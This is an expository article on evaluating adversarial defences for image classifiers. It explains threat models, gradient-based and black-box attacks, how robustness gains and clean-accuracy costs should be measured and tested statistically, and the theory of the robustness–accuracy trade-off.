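# Interpreting the robustness gains of defended classifiers over their undefended base models

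## Defended classifiers, undefended base models and accuracy under attack

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. A network can label ordinary photographs very accurately and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that somebody has deliberately altered by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences against them. To judge a defence, they usually attack both a classifier without it (the base model) and the same or a matched classifier with it (the defended model), then count how many inputs each still labels correctly. The meaning of these counts depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, how good the attack is, and which base model the researchers picked.

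### One altered photograph

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

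The network's gradient, which measures how its error changes as each pixel changes, determined whether each pixel moved up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect using a unit that adds up n inputs with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. An image has thousands of inputs, so imperceptible changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

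### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because without one nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Most work limits the attacker's capability with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm.

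The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest single entry, so an ℓ∞ budget limits how far any one pixel value may move. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, the usual budgets are ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ budget, which some papers write as 0.031, lets every colour value move by 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a change that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 budget, however, would let an attacker move a single value halfway across its range. Robust accuracies measured under different norms or at different values of ε are therefore not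 comparable.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defence, while a black-box attacker has only queries, training data or other models. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming a white-box attacker. They borrow a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about its design except a small, replaceable secret. A defence may draw fresh random numbers for each input and keep them secret, but it may not rely on the attacker being ignorant of the method. They therefore demand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

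These budgets don't closely reflect what real attackers do, as Carlini and colleagues admit. They still defend using them, arguing that a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy, A, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, R, is the share that it labels correctly no matter which permitted perturbation δ the attacker adds. For a classifier f and n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ,

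R = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ],

where the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Making no change at all is a permitted perturbation, so R can never exceed A.

Computing the maximum exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard. Evaluators instead run an attack, which produces one candidate perturbation per input. If the classifier errs on the candidate, the maximum for that input is 1 and the input is counted correctly. If the classifier gets the candidate right, the maximum may still be 1 at another point that the attack failed to find. For a deterministic classifier, measured robust accuracy is therefore always at or above the true value, and a weak attack overstates it.

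Certification methods prove that no permitted perturbation changes the label, which gives a lower bound on R, though often a very loose one. Most published comparisons use attacks instead, which give upper bounds.

### The attacks

An attacker can't tell from the number of mistakes how to change an input to cause more of them. Gradient-based attacks therefore maximize a smooth loss L instead, which grows as the classifier's support for the true label weakens.

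The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example, takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). This moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed for speed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does better by taking a series of smaller steps. After each step, it brings the result back within the budget if it exceeds it. PGD is often run from several random starting points.

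*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses two weaknesses of PGD. The first is that someone has to choose the step size. The paper's AutoPGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if progress has stopped, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The second weakness is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident. When Croce and Hein divided one CIFAR-10 model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, PGD went from ineffective to fairly accurate. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the gap between the scores of the true class and its nearest rival by the gap between the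 highest and third-highest scores, so that any such constant cancels.

Some attacks use no gradients. Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), recolours a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the true class's score falls relative to the other classes' scores. RayS, from Chen and Gu (2020), uses only the predicted label. It considers only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. It flips the signs block by block, uses a quick check to discard directions no better than the best so far, and finds by binary search how far along each remaining direction the label changes. A transfer attack computes its perturbations on one model and applies them to another, which works because different networks often make the same mistakes.

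AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that survived the previous ones: AutoPGD with cross-entropy, AutoPGD with a targeted form of DLR, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack. It has no settings to tune. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. It remains the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The robust accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on the true value. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used automatic search to assemble a different set of attacks, which lowered the best known figure for 29 of 45 leading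 defences on that leaderboard.

How much the choice of attack matters is easiest to see on a single network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a robust CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked it in several ways at ε = 8/255:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with standard training | 86.0% |
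| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Every figure below the first line is a valid upper bound on the same quantity, but the weakest attack alone would have made the network seem almost immune.

### Two techniques for awkward defences

Some defences make the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves, which is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, mostly with two techniques that are common in later evaluations.

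Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker approximate gradients through steps that have no usable gradient. Suppose a defence cleans an image x with a function g and then classifies the result with f, giving f(g(x)). If g involves rounding or compression, differentiating it gives no useful gradient. But g is meant to return nearly the same image, g(x) ≈ x, so the attacker can run the real g on the forward pass and treat it as the identity on the backward pass. The attacker then computes the gradient of f at g(x) and uses it to update x. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but usually good enough over enough steps. If g does not resemble the identity, the attacker can replace it on the backward pass with any smooth function that approximates it.

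Expectation over Transformation (EoT) is a way to attack defences that apply a random transformation before classifying. The gradient from one draw of the transformation may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws and follows the average. This is valid because the gradient of an expected value equals the expected value of the gradient. Each step of the attack takes more computing time because it needs many passes through the model.

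The robustness gain is a difference between two upper bounds, so it may err in either direction. For example, MeanSparse modifies a trained network's activation functions to suppress minor variations in its features. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the base model has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. With MeanSparse added, accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, an apparent gain of about 1.6 points. AutoPGD combined with BPDA lowers the defended model's accuracy to 73.10%, which is 0.6 points below the base model. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where the defended model's accuracy falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.67% for the base model under AutoAttack.

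### Families of defence

Adversarial training changes how the network learns. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as two opposing optimisations, min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ is the network's weights. At each step, PGD searches for perturbations δ of the current images that increase the loss L, and training then updates the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. All the extra work happens before deployment and produces a static model, meaning one whose weights and inputs stay fixed at inference.

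Input transformations alter the image before it reaches the network, for instance by cropping, rescaling or JPEG compression, and leave the network itself unchanged. Cropping and rescaling have usable gradients, so a white-box attacker can differentiate through them, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. JPEG compression does not, so an attacker can use BPDA to approximate them.

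Test-time defences often run an optimisation on every input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, divide them into input purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before a static model sees the image, and model adaptation, which adjusts the network's parameters or internal activations for each input. Both can make inference up to hundreds of times slower. They are also hard to attack properly, because the optimisation may have no usable gradient or a vanishing one, and some of these defences are random. A standard AutoAttack figure for one of them is therefore not very reliable. For such reasons, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, randomness or an inference-time optimisation loop from their leaderboard.

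Detectors are meant to flag suspicious inputs rather than classify them correctly. The definition of R does not cover them without a further rule for scoring rejections, because a rejected input is neither correctly nor incorrectly classified. That rule must also set the penalty for rejecting a clean image.

### Two kinds of base model

"Base model" can mean two different things. Often it is a standard network trained only on ordinary images, which may have a clean accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy near zero at 8/255. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports a robust accuracy of 5.4% for a plain CIFAR-10 model at 3/255, well under half the usual budget. In other work the base is a static model that adversarial training has already made robust, and the defence is added to it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine test-time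 defences on CIFAR-10, built on base models of both kinds. Three of the base models had a robust accuracy of 0.0% (one of them at only 2/255), another had 7.7%, and the other five had between 49.3% and 66.6%.

The same defence can appear to have very different effects on standard and robust base models. A standard network starts with a robust accuracy of zero, so a defence cannot lower it. A defence that only masks gradients may show an enormous gain until somebody attacks it properly. With a robust base model, a defence can raise or lower robust accuracy. The model's resistance comes from weights fitted to a particular kind of input, and a purifier that shifts the input, or an adaptation step that shifts the activations, may undo some of it. One purifier in the same study raised robust accuracy on a house-number classifier that started at 10.5% and lowered it on two CIFAR classifiers that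 started higher.

The two comparisons also test different things. A gain over a standard network, if it is real, means that the defence has some effect. But someone who could simply train a robust model would want to know whether the defence adds anything to adversarial training, and a gain over a standard network doesn't show that.

An adversarially trained model has to be compared with a standard network, and the right one is hard to find. Adversarial training changes the weights throughout the model, so there is no undefended version of the same trained model, only a matched network with the same architecture and, ideally, the same data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that papers on robust models almost never report the matched network's accuracy on ordinary images, so readers cannot work out how much of that accuracy the defence sacrifices.

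## How to read a gain, no change or a loss

Two subtractions describe the effect of a defence on a classifier. The robustness gain is

G = R_defended − R_base,

and the clean cost is

L = A_base − A_defended,

both in percentage points. A good defence has a high G and a low L. Either can be negative: G is below zero when the defence lowers robust accuracy, and L is below zero when it raises clean accuracy. For example, Croce and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 49.3%. They then added AID-purifier, a test-time defence that adjusts each input until a second network rates it as unlikely to be adversarial. Under direct attack the defended model scored 43.8%, so G was −5.5 points.

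### The nine combinations

Robust accuracy and clean accuracy can each go up, stay the same or go down. "Stay the same" means that the difference is too small to distinguish from measurement error.

| | Clean accuracy up (L < 0) | Clean accuracy same (L ≈ 0) | Clean accuracy down (L > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robust accuracy up (G > 0)** | Better on both counts, but the base model may have been poor | A free gain, if the attack on the defended model was strong enough | The usual trade, worthwhile only if attacks are common or costly enough |
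| **Robust accuracy same (G ≈ 0)** | A better classifier, but not a defence | No visible benefit, and any extra computing time is wasted | A cost with nothing in return |
| **Robust accuracy down (G < 0)** | Clean accuracy gained at the expense of robustness | Harmful under attack and no help otherwise | Worse on both counts |

Adversarial training usually belongs in the top right cell. Bunzel found that none of 186 robust models matched the clean accuracy of the best standard model. Whether the gain in robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends partly on the break-even attack share, the fraction of inputs that must be attacked before the gain outweighs the loss.

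A gain in both clean and robust accuracy, the top left cell, is often a reason to look harder at the base model. The AID-purifier paper reported that the purifier raised clean accuracy by 22 points and robust accuracy by 27 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. But the base model was the weak classifier mentioned earlier, which started at 10.5% robust accuracy. The purifier raised this to 29.1% under direct attack, a substantial gain, but Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can produce a classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy and 86% clean accuracy.

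Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences with black-box attacks in *Beware the Black-Box* and found real cases for the bottom row too. One defence, ADP, trains several networks together and pushes their predictions apart. On CIFAR-10 it had slightly higher clean accuracy than the undefended network but did slightly worse under attack, and the researchers had no explanation for this. Another, BaRT, applies a random series of image transformations. With the maximum of ten transformations, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 40 points to about 48%. It also mostly did worse than the undefended network under attack, except against the attacker who had all of the training data, where it gained at least 12 points. The same defence can therefore belong in different rows for different attackers.

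### Rescued and broken inputs

G is a net figure. To see what it nets out, sort the n test images into four groups according to which model still labels them correctly under attack:

- a images: both models
- b images: only the base model (the defence broke these)
- c images: only the defended model (the defence rescued these)
- d images: neither model

Then R_base = (a + b)/n and R_defended = (a + c)/n, so

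G = (c − b)/n.

The gain, G, is the share of attacked inputs that the defence rescues minus the share that it breaks. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same formula to compare two methods on the same test cases, calling the two terms "fixes" and "breaks". If G is zero, the defence may have done nothing, or it may have rescued many inputs and broken equally many others.

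Researchers first studied such exchanges on unaltered inputs. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) gave the name "negative flips" to inputs that an old model labels correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to attacked inputs in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They run a new attack against each model, and count an input as broken if the attack on the old model fails but the attack on the new one succeeds.

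They took seven robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, attacked them on 2,000 test images at 8/255, and considered every way of replacing one model with another. One replacement raised robust accuracy from 59.10% to 59.35%, a net gain of five images. It broke 109 images (5.45%) that the old model had classified correctly under attack, so it must have rescued 114 that the old model had got wrong. Another raised robust accuracy from 58.45% to 59.35% by rescuing 144 images and breaking 126. Even when the new model was the more robust of the two, it broke roughly 2% to 6% of the images. The same arithmetic applies when a purifier is added to a model, though two separately trained models probably disagree more often than a model with and without a purifier.

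The broken inputs can matter more to an operator than the average. Angioni and colleagues describe a malware detector whose update lets through a program that the old version caught. Preventing flips on clean inputs also doesn't prevent them under attack. When Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned one of the new models with the method of Yan and colleagues, which considers only clean inputs, its clean accuracy rose from 87.1% to 94.7% but its robust accuracy fell from about 59% to 16%.

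### How much room there is for a gain

Since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the gain has a ceiling:

G ≤ A_defended − R_base = (A_base − R_base) − L.

The headroom, A_base − R_base, is the most robust accuracy a defence can gain if clean accuracy stays the same, and it shrinks by one point for every point by which the defence lowers clean accuracy. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, so its headroom is 41.5 points. A defence that lowered its clean accuracy by 10 points could gain at most 31.5 points. The most a defence can lose is R_base, because robust accuracy can't fall below zero.

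The size of G means little without the base model's figures. A 3-point gain over a strong robust model may be harder to achieve than a 30-point gain over a standard network.

A weak attack also leaves little room for improvement. If the base model still labels 99% of the attacked images correctly, a defence can gain at most one percentage point, so a result of "no change" is almost no evidence about whether the defence works. Mahmood and colleagues allow for this with rules of thumb that require larger gains where the base model does badly.

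### Attack success rate is a different quantity

Some papers report how often the attack succeeds instead of how often the classifier is right. The usual definition counts only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so the success rate is

s = (A − R)/A.

This can make a worse model look better. Take an invented example:

| | Base model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 60% |
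| Robust accuracy | 40% | 39% |
| Attack success rate | 58% | 35% |

Out of every 100 images, the attack overturns 55 of the base model's 95 correct labels and 21 of the defended model's 60. The attack success rate falls by 23 points, yet the defended model gets fewer attacked images right (39 against 40) and far fewer clean ones. The success rate leaves out images that a model mislabels before the attack, and the defended model mislabels many more of them. In the extreme case, a program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has an attack success rate of zero because nothing can change its answer, but its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

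A reader who knows the clean accuracy A and the attack success rate s can calculate the robust accuracy as R = A(1 − s), but should first check how the paper defines success. Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified, and that some count any change of label as a success.

### The same attack on both models, or the strongest on each

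Researchers can compare the two models by running the same attack on both, as Mahmood and colleagues do. This suits someone who wants to know whether the defence helps against a particular attacker, such as one who can only send queries. Researchers can also use the strongest known attack on each model, which may differ between the two. This suits someone who wants to know whether the defended model has fewer vulnerable inputs within the threat model.

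The second design needs several attacks, because none is the strongest against every model. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining them image by image, so that an image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack:

R = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over attacks k of 1[the model is right on image i under attack k].

This is at least as strict as using the average result of the most effective single attack. It also gives a way to compare defences A and B when A does better against one attack and worse against another.

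The choice of design can reverse the sign of G. When Croce and colleagues tested AID-purifier on CIFAR-10 with perturbations computed on the base model, it scored 56.0% and the base model scored 49.3%. That is an apparent gain of 6.7 points, compared with the loss of 5.5 points under direct attack. The gain fairly describes what happens if the attacker doesn't know about the purifier, but an attacker who does know about it will do better.

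A second test-time defence in the same study, known as HD, changes each input so as to raise the classifier's loss summed over all possible labels. The idea is that wrong labels will give way more easily than right ones. One base model had a robust accuracy of 63.0%, measured on 1,000 images:

| Perturbations used against the model with HD | Robust accuracy | G |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on the base model | 65.9% | +2.9 |
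| Computed on a version of HD with fewer steps | 61.1% | −1.9 |
| The worse of the two for each image | 61.0% | −2.0 |

Sometimes both designs give the same result. The "anti-adversary" defence increases a classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts, which should leave its decisions unchanged. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%. RayS, which uses only the final label, reduced both the base model and the defended model to 66.6%, and perturbations transferred from the base model reduced both to 63.7%. The transferred perturbations gave a lower R than RayS for both models, but G was zero under both attacks.

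### Why the sign of a small gain is uncertain

Both measured robust accuracies are upper bounds. Suppose that the figure is too high by e_base for the base model and by e_defended for the defended one. Then

measured G = true G + e_defended − e_base.

The measured gain is too large if the attack on the defended model was less thorough than the attack on the base model, and too small if it was more thorough. A measured gain of one or two points could therefore be a real loss, and a small measured loss could be a real gain. In practice, e_defended is probably the larger error, because researchers have spent years improving attacks on static models, while a new test-time defence may have faced only a handful of attempts to break it. This makes a small measured gain less convincing than a small measured loss.

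The gain is simpler to interpret when the base model's measured robust accuracy is 0%. Its true robust accuracy must also be 0%, so e_base is zero and the measured G is an upper bound on the true gain. Croce and colleagues studied a defence that corrects a network's internal activations as it runs. At a budget of 2/255, the base model scored 0%. The defended model scored 34.5% on perturbations transferred from the base model, 9.5% under PGD adapted with BPDA, and 5.6% under AutoPGD with BPDA. All three figures are upper bounds on the gain, and a better attack might lower the 5.6% further.

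Further attacks can only lower a model's measured robust accuracy, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Adversarial Frontiers* to save computing time. Their set of attacks can be run with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the model, and they suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 first. If its robust accuracy is already below that of an established model tested with 12,000, the tester can reject it. This ranking holds for those attacks but is not a proof, because a new attack could still lower the established model's score. Proving it would take a certified lower bound on the established model's robust accuracy that exceeds the new defence's measured robust accuracy.

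### Sampling error and paired tests

A finite test set adds another uncertainty, which a better attack doesn't remove. Take the HD comparison again, with 63% for the base model and 61% for the defended one on 1,000 images. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.63 × 0.37/1000 + 0.61 × 0.39/1000) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 points. The measured loss of 2 points is smaller than that, and a 95% interval runs from about −6.3 to +2.3. Croce and colleagues print ±0.14 beside the 61.0%, but this can't be the sampling error, which is about 1.5 points for that figure alone. It presumably reflects the randomness of the defence.

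The samples are not independent, however, because both models faced the same images. Both get the easy images right and the hopeless ones wrong, and these have no effect on G. McNemar's test uses only the images on which the models disagree. If the defence made no difference on average, each of these would be equally likely to be a rescue or a break. With c rescued and b broken, the test statistic is

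χ² = (|c − b| − 1)²/(c + b),

and a value above 3.841 corresponds to p < 0.05. *BACH* (2018), a competition in classifying images of breast tissue, used this version to compare its leading entries.

The two HD accuracies reveal only the net loss of 20 images, not how many images changed sides. The counts in this table are illustrative, and both rows are consistent with 63% and 61%:

| | Both right | Rescued | Broken | Both wrong | χ² | p |
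|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flips | 590 | 20 | 40 | 350 | 6.02 | 0.014 |
| Many flips | 520 | 90 | 110 | 280 | 1.81 | 0.18 |

A net loss of 20 images is unlikely to be chance if only 60 flipped, but it is unremarkable if 200 did. G is the same in both cases, so readers can't run the test if a paper gives only the two accuracies. Angioni and colleagues' figures are enough to run it. With 144 images rescued and 126 broken, χ² = 1.07, so their gain of 0.9 points could easily be chance.

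*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends replacing the χ² approximation with an exact binomial calculation when the counts are below about 50. In the "few flips" case, the exact calculation gives p = 0.013, hardly different from the approximation. For example, one method in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* fixes eight cases and breaks one. The chance of a split at least that uneven in nine fair coin tosses is 2 × (9 + 1)/512, or about 0.04.

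Someone who compares many defences will find a few statistically significant differences by chance, and should use a stricter threshold. With a very large test set, even a trivial difference becomes significant. A small p-value also applies only to the attacks that the researchers ran. If an attack is weak, testing ten times as many images makes the robustness estimate more precise, but it will still be too high.

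### Plotting the gain against the budget

It is better to treat G as a curve, G(ε), than as the single number at one perturbation budget used so far. At ε = 0 the attacker can change nothing, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy and G(0) = −L. A defence that loses clean accuracy therefore starts below its base model, and if it helps at any budget, the two robust accuracy curves must cross. At a very large ε the attacker can turn any image into any other, so neither model does better than guessing and G is close to zero.

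Two defences can also change places. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured several small CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ budgets. The standard network had a robust accuracy of 40%, 1% and 0%. Subtracting these from the results for two robust training methods gives the following gains:

| Training method | G at 1/255 | G at 4/255 | G at 8/255 |
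|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +22 | +31 | +8 |
| Training with a robust loss (KW) | +17 | +42 | +27 |

Testing only at 1/255 would favor adversarial training, while testing only at either of the larger budgets would favor KW. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 conference papers on robustness they looked at gave results for only one budget.

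The rankings of larger and more recent models also change with the attack budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. All ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. But they found only one pair that swapped order beyond the usual ℓ∞ budget, so most of the reordering under that norm seems to happen at smaller budgets. The curves of MeanSparse and its base model also cross.

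A defence may also be fitted too closely to one budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks changed slope at about the training budget. Training may have moved the decision boundary just past that distance, which would give a good score at the official budget but much less protection beyond it.

Drawing the whole curve can take little more computing time than measuring one point. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. The tester runs it once, records the size of each perturbation, and counts how many exceed any chosen ε. The attack may have missed a smaller perturbation, so every point on the curve is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which ran 15 attack methods against 16 defended models, also reports curves instead of single points.

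## Theory: when clean accuracy or robust accuracy must fall

Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. If the loss follows from the data, any real defence will lose some clean accuracy, however it is trained. If the loss comes from the training method or a shortage of images, it may be fixable. Theorists have proved results that support each view, under different assumptions. Other results show that adversarial training can also lower robust accuracy, so a negative robustness gain isn't always a measurement error.

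### A problem on which every very accurate classifier is fragile

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial problem with two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p (at least one half) and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

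With p = 0.95, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others barely predicts the label by itself, but if η = 3/√d, their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of ε = 2η can move every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class. Each weak feature's mean then goes from ηy to −ηy, and their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so the attacker needs a budget of only 0.06, whereas changing the sign of x₁ would take a budget of 1.

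Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this problem has robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p)

when ε is at least 2η. "Any" includes neural networks of every size, trained on unlimited data.

The proof is short. Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is right, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is wrong. Its clean error is pu + (1 − p)v, which is at most δ. After the attack, an input's weak features look exactly like those of the other class. If its first feature was right, the whole input now looks like a clean member of the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier returns the true label only if it would have made a mistake on that clean input, which happens with probability v. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs whose first feature was wrong right with probability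 u. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

pv + (1 − p)u ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · [pu + (1 − p)v] ≤ δp/(1 − p),

where the first step uses p ≥ 1/2.

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier that uses only x₁ achieves. Replacing the averaging classifier with that one lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by about 95 points. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that training a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, produces the same trade-off. Standard training gives it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes it ignore the weak features.

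### Splitting robust error into two parts

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity that holds for every classifier:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is 1 − A, the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error, B, is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. B is therefore A − R, which is the same quantity as the headroom in the previous section. Writing the identity for both models and subtracting gives

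G = (B_base − B_defended) − L.

A defence raises robust accuracy only if it reduces boundary error by more than its clean cost.

The identity doesn't force a trade-off, since both errors can be zero. To show that one can occur, Zhang and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% error with or without an attack. The example is rather artificial, because the attacker moves a point to a place where a different label is correct, whereas the panda photograph still shows a panda after the attack.

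The training method that Zhang and colleagues derive, TRADES, replaces the two error counts with smooth losses that a network can minimise:

min over f of E[ loss(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) · max over X′ within ε of X of loss(f(X), f(X′)) ].

The first term of the TRADES loss penalises wrong predictions on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the prediction for a clean input X and the prediction for the worst nearby input X′. Ordinary adversarial training has one term, which compares the prediction for X′ with the true label Y. The second TRADES term uses no label, so training can also use unlabelled images. For two classes, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that a sum of this kind gives an upper limit on how far robust error exceeds the best achievable natural error, and that no tighter limit of this form holds for every distribution.

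The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In the stripes example, a very small weight leads to the striped classifier and a very large one to the constant classifier. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point, so the trade-off evidently depends a great deal on the dataset.

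### Are image classes far enough apart?

Both constructions let the attacker make an input of one class look like an input of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether that is possible in real image datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. If the smallest such distance is more than 2ε, perturbations of size at most ε cannot turn two of these images with different labels into the same input.

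| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. A few images in Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection, have similar faults.

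Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart, where a class is the set of all images it could contain. The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still within r of its own class and more than 2r − r = r from every other class, so its label doesn't change. Clean and robust accuracy are therefore both 100%.

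The two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example don't meet this condition. The first feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and the normal distributions of the other features have unlimited tails, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close. The perturbation budget is also at least as large as the distance between the class means in each weak feature, whereas typical image budgets are well below the distances in the table.

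Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theorem, which covers every image a class could contain, and their table, which covers only finite samples. Separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible, but not necessarily easy to learn. In practice, a program with 50,000 training images can measure distances only to those images, and a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training dog than to any training cat.

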